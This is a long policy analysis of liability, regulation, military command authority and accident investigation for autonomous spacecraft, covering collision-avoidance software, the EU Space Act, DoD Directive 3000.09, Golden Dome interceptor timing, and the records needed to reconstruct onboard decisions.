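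The FCC presumes that an application that complies with its rules is in the public interest. Its default licence term for most systems is 20 years, during which an operator will replace its avoidance software many times. Operators have to notify the FCC within 30 days of a significant change to their debris plans. That requirement might cover a major change in how satellites avoid collisions, but probably not a routine update, which the faulty update in the Canadian example would have appeared to be.

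AIAA found in April 2025 that the United States had no explicit process for authorising and supervising newer space activities such as satellite servicing. The Office of Space Commerce has since proposed a voluntary certification, and the FCC plans to incorporate these certificates into its licences where it can. The FCC is also asking whether satellites should have to remain able to avoid collisions until they re-enter the atmosphere.

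The European Union is trying to write a more specific rule. The Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. The law firm E+H reports that a compromise text of March 2026 replaced a largely declaratory article on orbital traffic with operational rules on who has priority in collision avoidance. If those rules survive, they would help to settle fault between the parties to a collision, because one of them would have had to give way.

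The proposed EU Space Act is a long way from being law. On 29 May the EU's Competitiveness Council found the text not ready for adoption, according to de Selding's *EU Council, as expected, sends proposed EU Space Act back*. Governments still disagreed about military systems, satellites with both civil and military uses, and foreign operators. All member states had kept a formal reservation on the text, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). The Journal of Space Commerce expected negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament to begin in late 2026, so the Act is unlikely to bind anyone before 2027.

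A change through the United Nations would probably take longer. Any party can propose an amendment to the Liability Convention, but it takes effect only after a majority of the parties have accepted it, and it binds only the parties that accept it. The states with the largest automated fleets could refuse to accept it. Bernal thinks a comprehensive new treaty might be counterproductive, because a few governments could delay it until the technology had moved on. He would start with agreements among willing states and operators.

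### Paying without proof of fault

Strict liability in orbit would remove the argument about what fault means and give operators a reason to be more careful than custom requires. An operator that ignores 1,000 conjunctions with satellites worth $50 million each, all with a collision probability just below the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, should expect 0.1 collisions, or $5 million of damage to others. It might pay nothing under the fault rule, because it followed normal practice, but under strict liability its expected bill would be $5 million. Ignoring only risks below Starlink's threshold of 3 in 10 million would reduce that to $15,000, and the saving might well justify the extra propellant.

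Strict liability is hard to apply when two spacecraft collide, because each has damaged the other. If a $1 million satellite and a $500 million observatory collide and neither operator was careless, the rule applied literally would make the satellite's operator pay $500 million and receive $1 million. A workable version would need an exception or a rule of priority, such as making the operator whose spacecraft should have given way liable. Lawyers would then argue about right of way, which is a narrower question than fault.

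Bernal proposes a guarantee fund that would compensate victims for demonstrated harm before anyone had assigned blame. Investigators would then divide responsibility among the operator, the designer, the certifier and the people who wrote the standards. The Brazilian owner would be compensated without having to wait while Canada and India argued. In the interview he doesn't explain who would pay into the fund or how large it should be. A flat contribution would make careful operators subsidise careless ones, so contributions would have to reflect risk, which someone would have to measure.

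If insurance were compulsory, insurers could charge more for an untested avoidance system or refuse to cover a spacecraft without an override. They would also pay victims if the operator had gone bankrupt. But insurers price risks well when losses are frequent and independent, and collisions between working satellites are very rare. Automation makes losses less independent, because one faulty update can affect every satellite in a fleet on the same day. Fragments from a collision can also do damage decades after a yearly policy has expired.

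In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on indemnification and on bonds that would guarantee the safe disposal of satellites (FCC, 2024). It reopened the questions in 2024. The new Part 100 rules include a $10 million bond for some constellations, but its purpose is to deter speculative applications. The bond shrinks as the operator launches its satellites and reaches zero when 90 per cent are in orbit, by which point the risk to others is nearing its maximum.

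### Liability for leaving certified limits

Bernal's other main proposal ties liability to limits that people have approved in advance. An operator would register what its system may decide on its own, under what conditions, and how people can override it. Others could consult the register before an encounter. An action inside the certified limits would be legally valid without approval at the time, though the operator could not deny responsibility for the result. An action outside them would create liability, even if it turned out well. An operator that had not registered its system would be fully liable for what the system did.

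This is close to pre-authorised autonomy with legal force. It would make several questions in the Canadian example easier to answer, since investigators could compare what the satellite did with what the operator had registered. It would also make unconstrained autonomy very expensive, because there would be no limits to certify.

Punishing beneficial actions seems harsh when only the operator's own spacecraft is at risk. A damaged probe far from Earth might have to break a certified limit to survive, and nobody else would be worse off. The rule makes more sense in a crowded orbit, where an unexpected manoeuvre can endanger satellites whose operators relied on the register.

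Certification would also need to cover what happens when a satellite is about to exceed its limits. Bernal suggests an independent onboard monitor that could veto a decision but not replace it with another. A veto is safe for many decisions, but in a conjunction it can lead to a collision, because the satellite continues towards the other object if the monitor blocks its burn. The monitor would need a certified alternative, such as a simple burn that people had checked beforehand, or at least a rule for when doing nothing is more dangerous.

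### What the public bears

The public carries some of the risk from satellites, most directly because parts of a spacecraft can survive re-entry and reach the ground. The FCC requires satellites in low orbit that will re-enter uncontrolled to do so within five years of the end of their mission, unless they have failed catastrophically. This rule reduces debris in orbit by bringing more objects down through the atmosphere.

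A fleet of 10,000 satellites with five-year lives would produce 2,000 re-entries a year. If each re-entry had a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring somebody, the fleet would cause about one injury every five years. At 1 in a million, it would cause one every 500 years. These figures are illustrative, and the risk depends much more on whether designers choose materials that burn up than on who commands the satellite. Automation matters when a spacecraft could steer its descent towards empty ocean, because a software error or the lack of an override could then endanger people who would otherwise have been safe.

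An injured person's protection under the absolute liability rule depends partly on nationality. The Convention excludes the launching state's own nationals, so an American hurt by an American satellite would have to rely on American law. A Canadian hurt by the same satellite is protected if a government takes up the claim, since individuals can't bring claims under the Convention themselves.

Debris in orbit harms the public slowly. Each collision makes some orbits more expensive to use, and operators will pass part of that cost on to customers and to taxpayers who fund weather and research satellites. Nobody has to compensate the public for this, because the Liability Convention covers death, injury, impaired health and damage to property, but not the increased danger of using an orbit.

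Lost services also fit the definition badly. If a collision cut off a remote clinic's internet connection, the satellite's owner would have lost property, but the clinic would have lost only a service, for which it might get a refund under its contract. A patient harmed because no one could reach a doctor would have suffered an injury, but would face a long argument about whether the collision had caused it.

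Taxpayers may also pay for a private company's mistake. If Canada had to compensate Brazil, the Canadian government would bear the cost unless Canadian law or the licence let it recover the money from the operator and the operator could afford to pay. Since 2020, the FCC has considered having companies indemnify the US government, which would move this cost back to the company. AIAA notes that the United States does the reverse for launches, where the government indemnifies companies against large third-party claims. This support can help a young industry, but it also makes the public insure decisions about automation that it had no part in making.

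## Who may authorise a military spacecraft to act when time is short?

A military satellite may have to react to attempted interference before its operator knows who is responsible or what they want. It might evade another object, approach another state's satellite, or use force. A mistaken evasion usually wastes some propellant, but a mistaken use of force could start a war, so an officer who may authorise evasion should not automatically be allowed to authorise force.

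### How other states could misread each action

Starlink satellites make more than a thousand avoidance burns a day, and SpaceX publishes their predicted paths, so an observer learns almost nothing from one more burn. An early-warning satellite, which watches for the heat of missile launches, rarely has a reason to move suddenly, so a rival government that sees it do so might conclude that its owner expects a war, or is about to start one and wants to protect its sensors first. By moving it, the owner also implicitly accuses whoever was nearby. If the move interrupts the satellite's view of missile bases, the owner's commanders may become more nervous as well.

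A satellite sent to photograph another and one sent to damage it can follow the same path until the last few minutes, and the target's owner can't tell which it is. But the approaching side normally chooses when to begin, so lack of time is a poor reason to let software decide when to begin, even if software flies the final stretch.

Force in orbit includes jamming a radio link or dazzling a sensor, as well as destroying a target. Jamming may do no permanent damage, but a government that suddenly loses contact with its early-warning satellite could think a nuclear attack is starting. A weapon that shoots at missiles could also fire on a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew if the rocket is misidentified as an attack.

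These dangers are plausible, but little public evidence shows how often governments misread military manoeuvres. China's 2021 complaint to the United Nations about Starlink at least shows that commercial satellites can become a diplomatic matter when they pass near something a government values highly.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US rule on autonomy and force is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, last reissued in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement, according to the department's announcement of the 2023 version.

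The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that neither the 2023 policy nor the 2012 version makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who will determine it. Some flexibility is sensible, since a weapon that defends against missiles leaves less time for judgment than one that hunts for tanks. But the wording gives little help to an officer who has to decide how much to delegate.

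The Pentagon's definitions cause a similar difficulty. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the Pentagon gives examples of these groups, such as a particular formation of tanks, but does not explain how narrow a group must be. An officer might authorise a weapon in orbit to fire at any missile launched from one named base in the next ten minutes. If those missiles count as a specific group, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even though nobody has seen any of its targets.

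The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, including non-kinetic force, so it probably applies to a satellite built to jam others. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not limit what the software decides when an unarmed early-warning satellite takes evasive action or an unarmed inspection satellite approaches a foreign one. Other military orders may set such limits, but this is a large gap if the manoeuvre itself could provoke a crisis.

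In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 text to account for AI's growing capabilities, as reported in the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed in September, but no replacement appears to have been published, so the 2023 text still seems to be current.

### An "authority architecture"

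*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a June 2026 article in The Space Review, proposes rules for manoeuvres as well as force. Its author imagines an early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit that detects an approaching object and has "mere seconds" to evade it or deploy countermeasures. The author argues that the signal delay makes human control impossible, and asks whether a machine should have the authority to make a move that could set off an international crisis.

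The Space Force's basic doctrine of April 2025 defines orbital warfare but, the author complains, does not settle what an autonomous vehicle may decide. The article recommends three changes:

- Doctrine should state the thresholds beyond which a spacecraft may decide for itself, and who is responsible if it decides wrongly.
- Designers should build these limits into the hardware and software from the start, because adding them later to very expensive systems could fail.
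- A spacecraft that acts while out of contact should record each decision in a form nobody can alter, so that the chain of command can audit it once contact returns.

Signal delay is the weakest part of the argument, because the round trip to geostationary orbit takes only a quarter of a second. People take far longer to understand a warning and agree on a response.

The time available for a decision depends mainly on how far away the satellite can detect the threat. Suppose the other object closes at 100 metres a second, and the satellite can accelerate at 0.1 metres per second squared, which is high for a large satellite. If it detects the object at 1 kilometre, it has ten seconds and can move only 5 metres, perhaps less than the span of its solar panels, so giving the software authority to move would hardly help. At 100 kilometres it has nearly 17 minutes, enough for an officer on duty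 to decide and still leave time for the burn.

The case for delegation is strongest between these distances. At 10 kilometres, the satellite has 100 seconds to move. Software that acts at once can move it 500 metres, but waiting a minute for approval cuts that to 80 metres. Even if the satellite moves the full 500 metres, an attacker that can steer may follow it. A better sensor might protect the satellite more than a faster decision, and would also give people time to find out whether the object is a threat.

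The argument about jamming is stronger. If an adversary cuts the link, nobody can approve the satellite's actions, so it needs a rule to follow. But if its software gets more freedom whenever the link fails, the adversary can choose when that happens. The adversary could repeatedly jam the satellite and fly an object close to it, making it leave its position each time, until it ran low on propellant. A safer rule would allow small evasive manoeuvres that keep the missile bases in view, but give the satellite no additional authority to approach other objects or use force.

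A later audit would help the Space Force correct bad rules and hold someone responsible for them. It would do little to calm a rival government, which would have to react before the audit and might never see the result. The article also calls for thresholds without suggesting any, although setting them is the hardest part.

### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an advance control directive, in which a commander would authorise what an autonomous system may do during a specified period when people can't intervene. She bases it on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides which medical treatments to accept if they later can't speak for themselves.

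The commander would prepare a document with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast events in simulation so that people could examine each decision, and could speed up very slow events. The document would describe the system and the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's aims and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. The system would record its actions and send the record when contact resumed.

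By signing, the commander would accept responsibility for the result. Devitt argues that this is fair only if the commander had the relevant facts and was free to refuse. She also argues that anyone who believes an autonomous weapon is justified should have to set out the reasons in a directive that others can examine, though she does not claim that any particular weapon is justified.

This is pre-authorised autonomy with a named signatory. For the early-warning satellite, a directive might last three days. If an unidentified object came within 20 kilometres and the link had been down for five minutes, the satellite would be allowed to change its speed by up to 1 metre a second, as long as it kept its assigned region in view. It would not be allowed to approach or interfere with the object.

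The main objection is that nobody can consent in advance to a situation they have not foreseen. Much of the evidence for this comes from Devitt herself, who reports that advance directives in medicine have helped some patients but often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment. She replies that planners can restrict a machine to functions whose behaviour they find acceptable, and that the machine cannot reconsider the agreement.

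The restriction is a good answer, but the machine's inability to depart from its directive is partly a weakness. A doctor may notice that a directive no longer fits the patient, whereas a satellite will keep applying its directive even when it no longer fits the situation. Unlike an illness, a military opponent will also try to create situations that the directive handles badly. And the commander is accepting risks for other people, including foreigners who have had no say.

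The objection is weaker for evasion, because the commander can limit the damage without foreseeing the context. A small burn that lets the sensor keep observing is unlikely to be disastrous in any situation. Such limits work less well for the use of force, since a single shot at the wrong target could have enormous consequences. A short expiry date on the authorisation helps in both cases, because an officer can know roughly what the political situation will be over the next three days but not over the next five years.

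### How much time an interceptor leaves

Missile defence in orbit has the strictest time limit. Golden Dome is a planned American missile shield that Trump ordered in January 2025. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force selects technical direction agent for SBI program* describes part of the shield, a constellation of interceptors in low orbit that could hit missiles during boost, while their engines are firing, or later in flight. *The "Golden Dome"*, the abstract of a talk in the American Physical Society's archive, gives two reasons for intercepting missiles from space during boost. A missile can use serious countermeasures after boost, and interceptors on land, ships or aircraft can't reach it from a safe position during boost.

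Suppose the engines burn for three minutes, and sensors need 45 seconds to detect the missile and establish its course. If an interceptor averages 4 kilometres a second, the distance it can cover is

r = 4 × (180 − 45 − H) kilometres

where H is the number of seconds people take to approve the shot. The area it can defend shrinks with the square of that distance, so the operator needs more interceptors to keep one within range.

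| Time for approval | Reach of an interceptor | Interceptors needed, compared with instant approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 540 km | 1 |
| 30 s | 420 km | 1.7 times as many |
| 60 s | 300 km | 3.2 times as many |
| 90 s | 180 km | 9 times as many |

A short chain of approval could easily take a minute, with 20 seconds for an operator to check the track, 30 for a senior officer to hear the report and decide, and 10 to send the order. Scientific American reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that countering ten long-range missiles launched at almost the same time would take about 7,800 interceptor satellites. If such a fleet allowed no time for approval, adding a minute for it would raise the number to about 25,000. The real figures would depend on the design, but allowing time for human approval in a small attack looks extremely expensive, though not strictly impossible.

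Nobody could approve each shot in time against hundreds of missiles at once. A person could still approve the defence as a whole and leave the software to match interceptors to missiles. Even that may be difficult for Golden Dome's first stage. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* reports that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, says this stage is meant to protect against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack tries to kill the country's leaders. If they alone could approve the defence, they might be killed before doing so, so they would have to delegate that authority beforehand.

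### What officials have said about approval

Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) reports that Guetlein wants operators to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to choose more as a fight speeds up. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant's *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026), he added in September that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that Major General Mark Piper of the North American air defence command has argued for moving from systems that depend on decisions at human speed to a network that can respond in milliseconds. In Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026), another defence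 official gave AI the smaller role of rapidly presenting options to decision-makers.

These statements are compatible if a person approves shots in peacetime and software takes over in a large attack. But a surprise attack begins in peacetime, when a person would still have to approve shots. None of the officials specifies who could hand control to the software, or whether that person could do so within the three minutes of a boost phase.

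Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, make the same point. They accept that people can't decide on each shot, but ask who determines that the threat has accelerated and what happens if an adversary learns what triggers the change. They recommend rules that people write and rehearse in advance, as Israel does for its automatic missile warnings. The comparison is useful, but Israel has tested its rules against thousands of real launches, and an interceptor fleet could not be tested that way. A false siren also does far less harm than an interceptor fired at the wrong rocket.

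Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton told Defense One (2025) that AI could move people from "in the loop" to a supervisory role in which they still oversee firing. In boost phase, however, a supervisor would have only seconds to notice a mistake and stop the interceptor, so supervision would differ little from approving the rules beforehand.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep effective supervision of autonomous weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, as Devitt explains. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Most interceptors would fall outside this ban because they target missiles, but people might still be unable to intervene in time. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets but told a conference that people must be confident it will deliver violence "only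 where we intend it to be delivered" (Associated Press). For interceptors, that confidence would have to come largely from tests.

There are no such tests yet. Twelve companies are building prototypes, and in August 2026 Guetlein announced that they had passed the first of four stages. Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026) adds that the Pentagon has not decided whether to buy any, and that the programme plans its first actual interceptions for June 2029. Guetlein would not discuss the test schedule or whether the companies would shoot at live targets.

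Secrecy makes it hard to tell what rule the Pentagon intends to use. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* describes the details of Golden Dome as "largely secret". El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that a spokesperson cited operational security when declining to explain the first stage further. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes an unclassified but unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both may be accurate, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine concerns the future.

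The question now applies to deployed weapons as well as prototypes. On 14 September 2026 the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, confirmed that the United States already has weapons in orbit to defend its forces. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that no American official had said so plainly before, but they do not say what the weapons do or who may order their use.

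## Can a decision be reconstructed and judged afterwards?

An investigator reviewing a spacecraft's decision must establish what happened, why the spacecraft took that action rather than another, whether the rule behind it was sound, and who approved it. Each needs its own evidence. Telemetry may show that an engine fired at ten past three, but it won't show which manager chose the manoeuvre threshold two years earlier or whether that manager had a good reason.

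### How far each arrangement can answer

| Question | Ground approval | Pre-authorised autonomy | Unconstrained autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Compare telemetry with the commands sent | Compare telemetry with the onboard log | The same, if the software keeps a log |
| Why that action? | Read the minutes and ask the approvers | Rerun the software with the same inputs | Rerun it, if it has not changed itself since |
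| Was the rule sound? | Examine the procedure and the flight rules | Examine the limits and the tests behind them | No binding rule exists, so examine the design |
| Who approved it? | Whoever signed the command file | Whoever approved the rules and the software release | Whoever approved the launch |

Ground approval leaves names, dates and minutes, but not always reasons, because the minutes may record only that a review board agreed. The SOHO reviewers didn't know that the procedure they accepted switched off a gyroscope, so even a perfect transcript of their discussion couldn't have included their reasons for accepting that step. An investigator can interview the people involved, but their memories become less reliable once they know how the decision turned out.

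An engineer can rerun fixed rules if the inputs, settings and exact software version survive. The onboard planner on NASA's Perseverance rover is well suited to this kind of reconstruction. JPL (2025) explains that it reschedules the rover's activities only on set occasions, such as when the rover wakes up or an activity fails or ends early. To save computing time, it doesn't move activities it has already placed. An engineer who knows the order in which it considered the activities can therefore work out why one ran late or was dropped.

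A rerun on Earth may not match what the Perseverance rover did. The ground simulator contains parts of the flight software and starts from the rover's telemetry, but Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, list the remaining differences. Simulated activities take different lengths of time from the real ones, so the simulator reschedules at different moments. It also uses predicted battery charge and temperatures. An exact replay would need the values the rover measured.

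Rerunning a learned controller may reproduce its decision without explaining it. Given the same inputs and the same weights (the numbers set by training), InnoCube's neural network should produce the same torques. An engineer could then change one input at a time to see what would have changed the output. These tests describe how the network behaves, but they don't provide a reason for the decision that an investigator could assess. To judge whether the decision was sound, the investigator has to examine the training, including whether the simulator was realistic and whether the scoring rule rewarded the right things. If a controller keeps learning in orbit, the operator has to save the weights it had when it made the decision so that it can be rerun.

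### One burn, four months later

Suppose a satellite acting under approved rules fires its engine to avoid a dead rocket stage. Two days later it passes uncomfortably close to another company's satellite, and four months after that the company asks for an explanation. The operator's log records a collision probability of 4 in 10,000, a threshold of 1 in 10,000, and a burn that shifted the satellite by 400 metres.

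That isn't enough to judge the response, because two different situations could have produced the same Pc. Under the simplified formula used earlier, with a combined radius of 10 metres, the Pc fits either a predicted miss of 300 metres with an uncertainty of 200 metres or a predicted direct hit with an uncertainty of 350 metres. In the first case, moving 400 metres further away cuts the Pc to about 3 in a million, well below the threshold. In the second, the same burn leaves it at 2 in 10,000, still twice the threshold. Without the CDM, an investigator can't tell whether the satellite responded well or badly.

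The operator may also have updated its software since. If the current version assumes a combined radius of 4 metres, a rerun of the first case gives a Pc of 6.5 in 100,000 and no burn. An investigator who didn't know about the change would conclude that the satellite had malfunctioned.

A usable decision record for this burn needs at least the following fields.

| Field | What nobody can establish without it | Question that fails |
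|---|---|---|
| Times of the warning, decision and burn, on one clock | Whether the warning came before the decision | What happened? |
| Burn ordered and burn measured | Whether the engine did what the software ordered | What happened? |
| Every CDM received, including rejected ones | What data the software had | Why that action? |
| The satellite's own predicted path | What miss distance it calculated | Why that action? |
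| Software version and settings | Whether a rerun is a fair test | Why that action? |
| Other burns that the software considered | Whether it had a better option | Why that action? |
| Reasons for the threshold, with test results | Whether the limits were reasonable when people set them | Was the rule sound? |
| Later tracking of all the objects involved | Whether the burn reduced the danger | Was the rule sound? |
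| Names of the approvers, and what they had in front of them | Who could have decided differently, and on what information | Who approved it? |
| Overrides, waivers and messages to other operators | Whether somebody changed or set aside the rule | Who approved it? |

The record must also cover decisions to do nothing. In the liability example, the Canadian satellite discarded a valid warning. A log that recorded only burns would have been empty, with no sign that there had been a decision to make.

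Later tracking of a single burn's outcome is weak evidence about whether the threshold was sound, because a collision can still happen under a sound threshold, and luck can prevent one for years under a reckless threshold. An operator with records of thousands of burns can judge the threshold better by checking whether the software's predictions were usually right.

Waivers, which are permissions to depart from a rule, matter because a mission may have more rules than its software can check. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that shortly before Perseverance landed, the team had automated about 60 of roughly 800 flight rules and relied heavily on manual checks for the rest. The mission also had to build a way to report and process waivers. Without one, an investigator could find that a command broke a rule without learning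 that someone had approved it.

Most of the evidence of whether a decision was sound and whether it was approved stays on the ground, so it can survive the loss of the spacecraft. But it can still be lost when staff leave, or if a company deletes an old software version to save trouble. A fragment from a collision can destroy another satellite decades later, so operators ought to keep these records long after their own satellite's life ends.

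### What the spacecraft can store and send

Castano and colleagues describe three kinds of data that JPL's missions send to Earth. "Channels" are repeated measurements, such as temperature. Event records are short messages that the software writes when something happens. Larger data products hold snapshots of things like the onboard memory. To understand a planner's choice, operators would also need its inputs and a trace of its steps, which may be too much data to send over a slow link.

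For satellites near Earth, data volume is a poor reason to leave out decision records. A Starlink satellite recalculates its path about 144 times a day. If each record took up 100 kilobytes, 9,800 satellites would produce about 140 gigabytes a day, which is trivial for a company that sells broadband. But a distant probe that transmits 1,000 bits a second would need 13 minutes to send one record of that size. If it re-planned 40 times a day, sending the records would take up almost nine hours of antenna time that could have been used to send scientific data.

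If the probe stores full records and waits for the ground to request the important ones, its memory will eventually fill up, and the software may overwrite the record of a decision before anybody knows that the decision mattered. A sensible compromise is to send a short summary of every decision and keep the full record on board for a fixed period.

If a spacecraft is lost, any record stored only on board is lost too, because investigators cannot recover a flight recorder from a wreck in orbit. A spacecraft should therefore send its inputs and chosen plan before any risky action if it has contact. ESA's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars in October 2016, but investigators could trace the failure because the lander had transmitted data to an orbiter during its descent.

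### JPL's attempts to explain onboard choices

In 2022 Castano and colleagues reported a trial of tools for understanding what a spacecraft had done and why. Six people, two of them from the research team, spent three days in the trial. They planned observations for the imagined tour of Neptune and Triton. The researchers then caused the simulated camera to reset, so that it captured only the less important of the features already on the list. The participants had to determine from telemetry whether the spacecraft had behaved properly.

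The participants compared the telemetry with 10,000 simulated outcomes, sorted into groups, to find the group that matched. A spacecraft engineer remarked that this could suggest, before the confirming data arrived, what the planner had chosen.

The method is useful for running a mission, but the closest simulation doesn't necessarily show what happened. Suppose software searching for plumes on Triton finds none. There may be no plumes, the detection threshold may be too high, or the sensor's gain may be wrong. Castano and colleagues propose using known error rates and repeated observations to estimate how likely each explanation is. These estimates could help a team decide what to check next, but they would be weak evidence for blaming anyone.

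*Operations for Autonomy* (Rossi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in different jobs need different explanations of what a spacecraft did. A power engineer might want to know which activity drained the battery, while a scientist might want to know why an observation never ran. Operators also have to judge whether the spacecraft's behaviour was "in family", or within the range they would expect, rather than whether it matched their exact prediction. One of JPL's tools displays each task's priority, the order in which the planner placed it, and the times when other tasks and resources allowed it to run. This is close to a complete explanation for a planner with explicit rules, but a neural network has no such list of constraints to display.

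JPL has since used similar tools on Perseverance, which has operated mainly through its planner since October 2023. Connell and colleagues describe software that rebuilds the rover's schedule from telemetry and produces an "as-run" copy of the plan. They found that earning people's trust was often harder than the development work. The correct explanation for the planner's behaviour can also be simpler than operators expect. Hazelrig and colleagues tell them to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as its limits allow, even if waiting would save energy. An operator who expected the planner to wait might suspect a fault.

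The biggest gap is in tools for understanding fault protection, which Castano and colleagues left to future work while concentrating on planning and scheduling. Fault responses played a part in the SOHO and Hitomi crises, and they are often what an investigator most needs to understand after an accident.

### Who may investigate

NASA's written rules for investigating its own mishaps classify accidents by injury and cost, and require staff to preserve evidence and assign the most serious cases to a formal board. The board looks for underlying causes so that NASA can prevent a repeat. It leaves discipline to others, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. NASA can require suppliers to cooperate as part of their contracts, which gives the board access to their staff and records. Because NASA appoints the board, the agency is in effect investigating itself, although DART's board criticised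 how NASA had managed the project.

A company that loses its own satellite decides how thoroughly to investigate, subject to pressure from its insurers, investors and customers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees investigations of commercial launch and re-entry accidents but doesn't regulate what satellites do in orbit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, agreed with the FAA in 2022 to lead the investigation when a commercial launch or re-entry kills or seriously injures someone, or when its debris seriously endangers the public. A collision between two uncrewed satellites in orbit would normally fall outside both agencies' work. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can demand information from its licensees, but investigating accidents is not its main job.

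Some writers on space policy have proposed an independent accident board modelled on the NTSB. The board could demand records from both operators before anyone overwrote them, question the software supplier, and publish findings that neither operator controlled. It would rarely have wreckage to examine, so it would depend on records even more than an air-crash investigator does. A law creating the board would therefore achieve little unless it also required operators to keep decision records.

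The board would also need cooperation from abroad. Under an international agreement, the state where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the states that registered, built and operated the aircraft have a role in it. No state owns an orbit, so governments would have to agree on another way to choose who leads. They would also have to decide how much flight software to share, since export controls cover much spacecraft technology.

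Collisions between working satellites are so rare that a permanent board might have nothing to do for years. It could start with near misses and failed avoidance manoeuvres instead. These happen often enough to reveal patterns, and people may speak more freely when there is no destroyed satellite to claim compensation for.

### What the owners published

NASA released only a summary of the DART investigation, about a year after the collision, and withheld the full report because it contained export-controlled information. The summary clearly explains what happened and which design choices were unsound. But outside engineers can't check the investigation board's reasoning against the underlying data, and the summary attributes decisions to "the team" without identifying who approved them.

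JAXA published much more about Hitomi within months of losing it. The report even includes the conversation that led to the missed check. It identifies the organisations responsible and what each did, but not the individuals. That seems right for a safety report, because people who expect to be named have a reason to say less.

ESA took about seven months to publish its inquiry into Schiaparelli. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The software used the sensor's maximum reading for too long, miscalculated the lander's orientation, and so calculated that the lander was below the ground. It then released the parachute and fired the braking engines for only a few seconds while the lander was still almost 4 kilometres up. The inquiry examined whether the software's rule was sound as well as what had happened. It criticised the model of the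 parachute's motion, the software's response to a saturated sensor, and the project's management of its suppliers.

Commercial companies choose what to disclose. In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, and a month later it explained the cause. As the lander flew over a crater rim, its altimeter correctly showed the ground dropping away by about 3 kilometres. The software classified the jump as a sensor error and stopped using the altimeter's readings. It then calculated that the lander had reached the surface when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander hovered there until its propellant ran out. ispace also disclosed that it had changed the landing site after the main design review.

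ispace's account was commendably frank, although outsiders had to rely on the company's own summary. The case also suggests that publishing the cause of a failure does not always prevent a similar one. ispace's lander failed in much the same way as JAXA's Hitomi, whose software rejected a correct star-tracker reading because it disagreed with a wrong estimate. JAXA had explained that failure seven years earlier.

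SpaceX was briefer about Starlink satellite 35956. In December 2025 it announced that it had lost contact with the satellite, which had vented its propellant tank and shed some trackable pieces. The company's next half-yearly report lists the satellite as removed from operation on 11 December and re-entered on 17 January, but doesn't mention the accident or count the satellite among SpaceX's disposal failures. There may be a good reason, since the removal date suggests that SpaceX had decided to retire the satellite before the accident. Still, someone who read only the report would not know about the accident.

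### SpaceX's half-yearly reports

SpaceX calls these reports a voluntary commitment, but the FCC has written the commitment into its licences. When the FCC approved part of the second-generation constellation in December 2022, it required SpaceX to disclose the following twice a year, according to Via Satellite (2022): conjunctions and the actions it took, satellites it removed from operation, re-entries, failed satellites, and any outage of the collision-avoidance system. The FCC counts it as an outage if even one satellite has a problem that prevents a manoeuvre from reducing the risk as intended.

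Two of the conditions require SpaceX to act if too many satellites fail. SpaceX must file an extra report if three first-generation satellites suffer disposal failures within a year. For the second generation, the FCC adds up the years that failed satellites will spend in orbit. If the total passes 100, SpaceX must stop launching second-generation satellites while the FCC reviews the causes of the failures.

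In July 2026 SpaceX reported a total of 0.81 years, all from one satellite at about 460 kilometres. Reaching the limit would take more than 120 such failures, though a failure in a higher orbit would count for more. The FCC should ask how SpaceX calculated the total, because it leaves out the 22 days between another satellite's failure on 3 June and its re-entry on 25 June. Those days hardly matter by themselves, but if SpaceX removes every satellite from the total once it has re-entered, the figure isn't cumulative.

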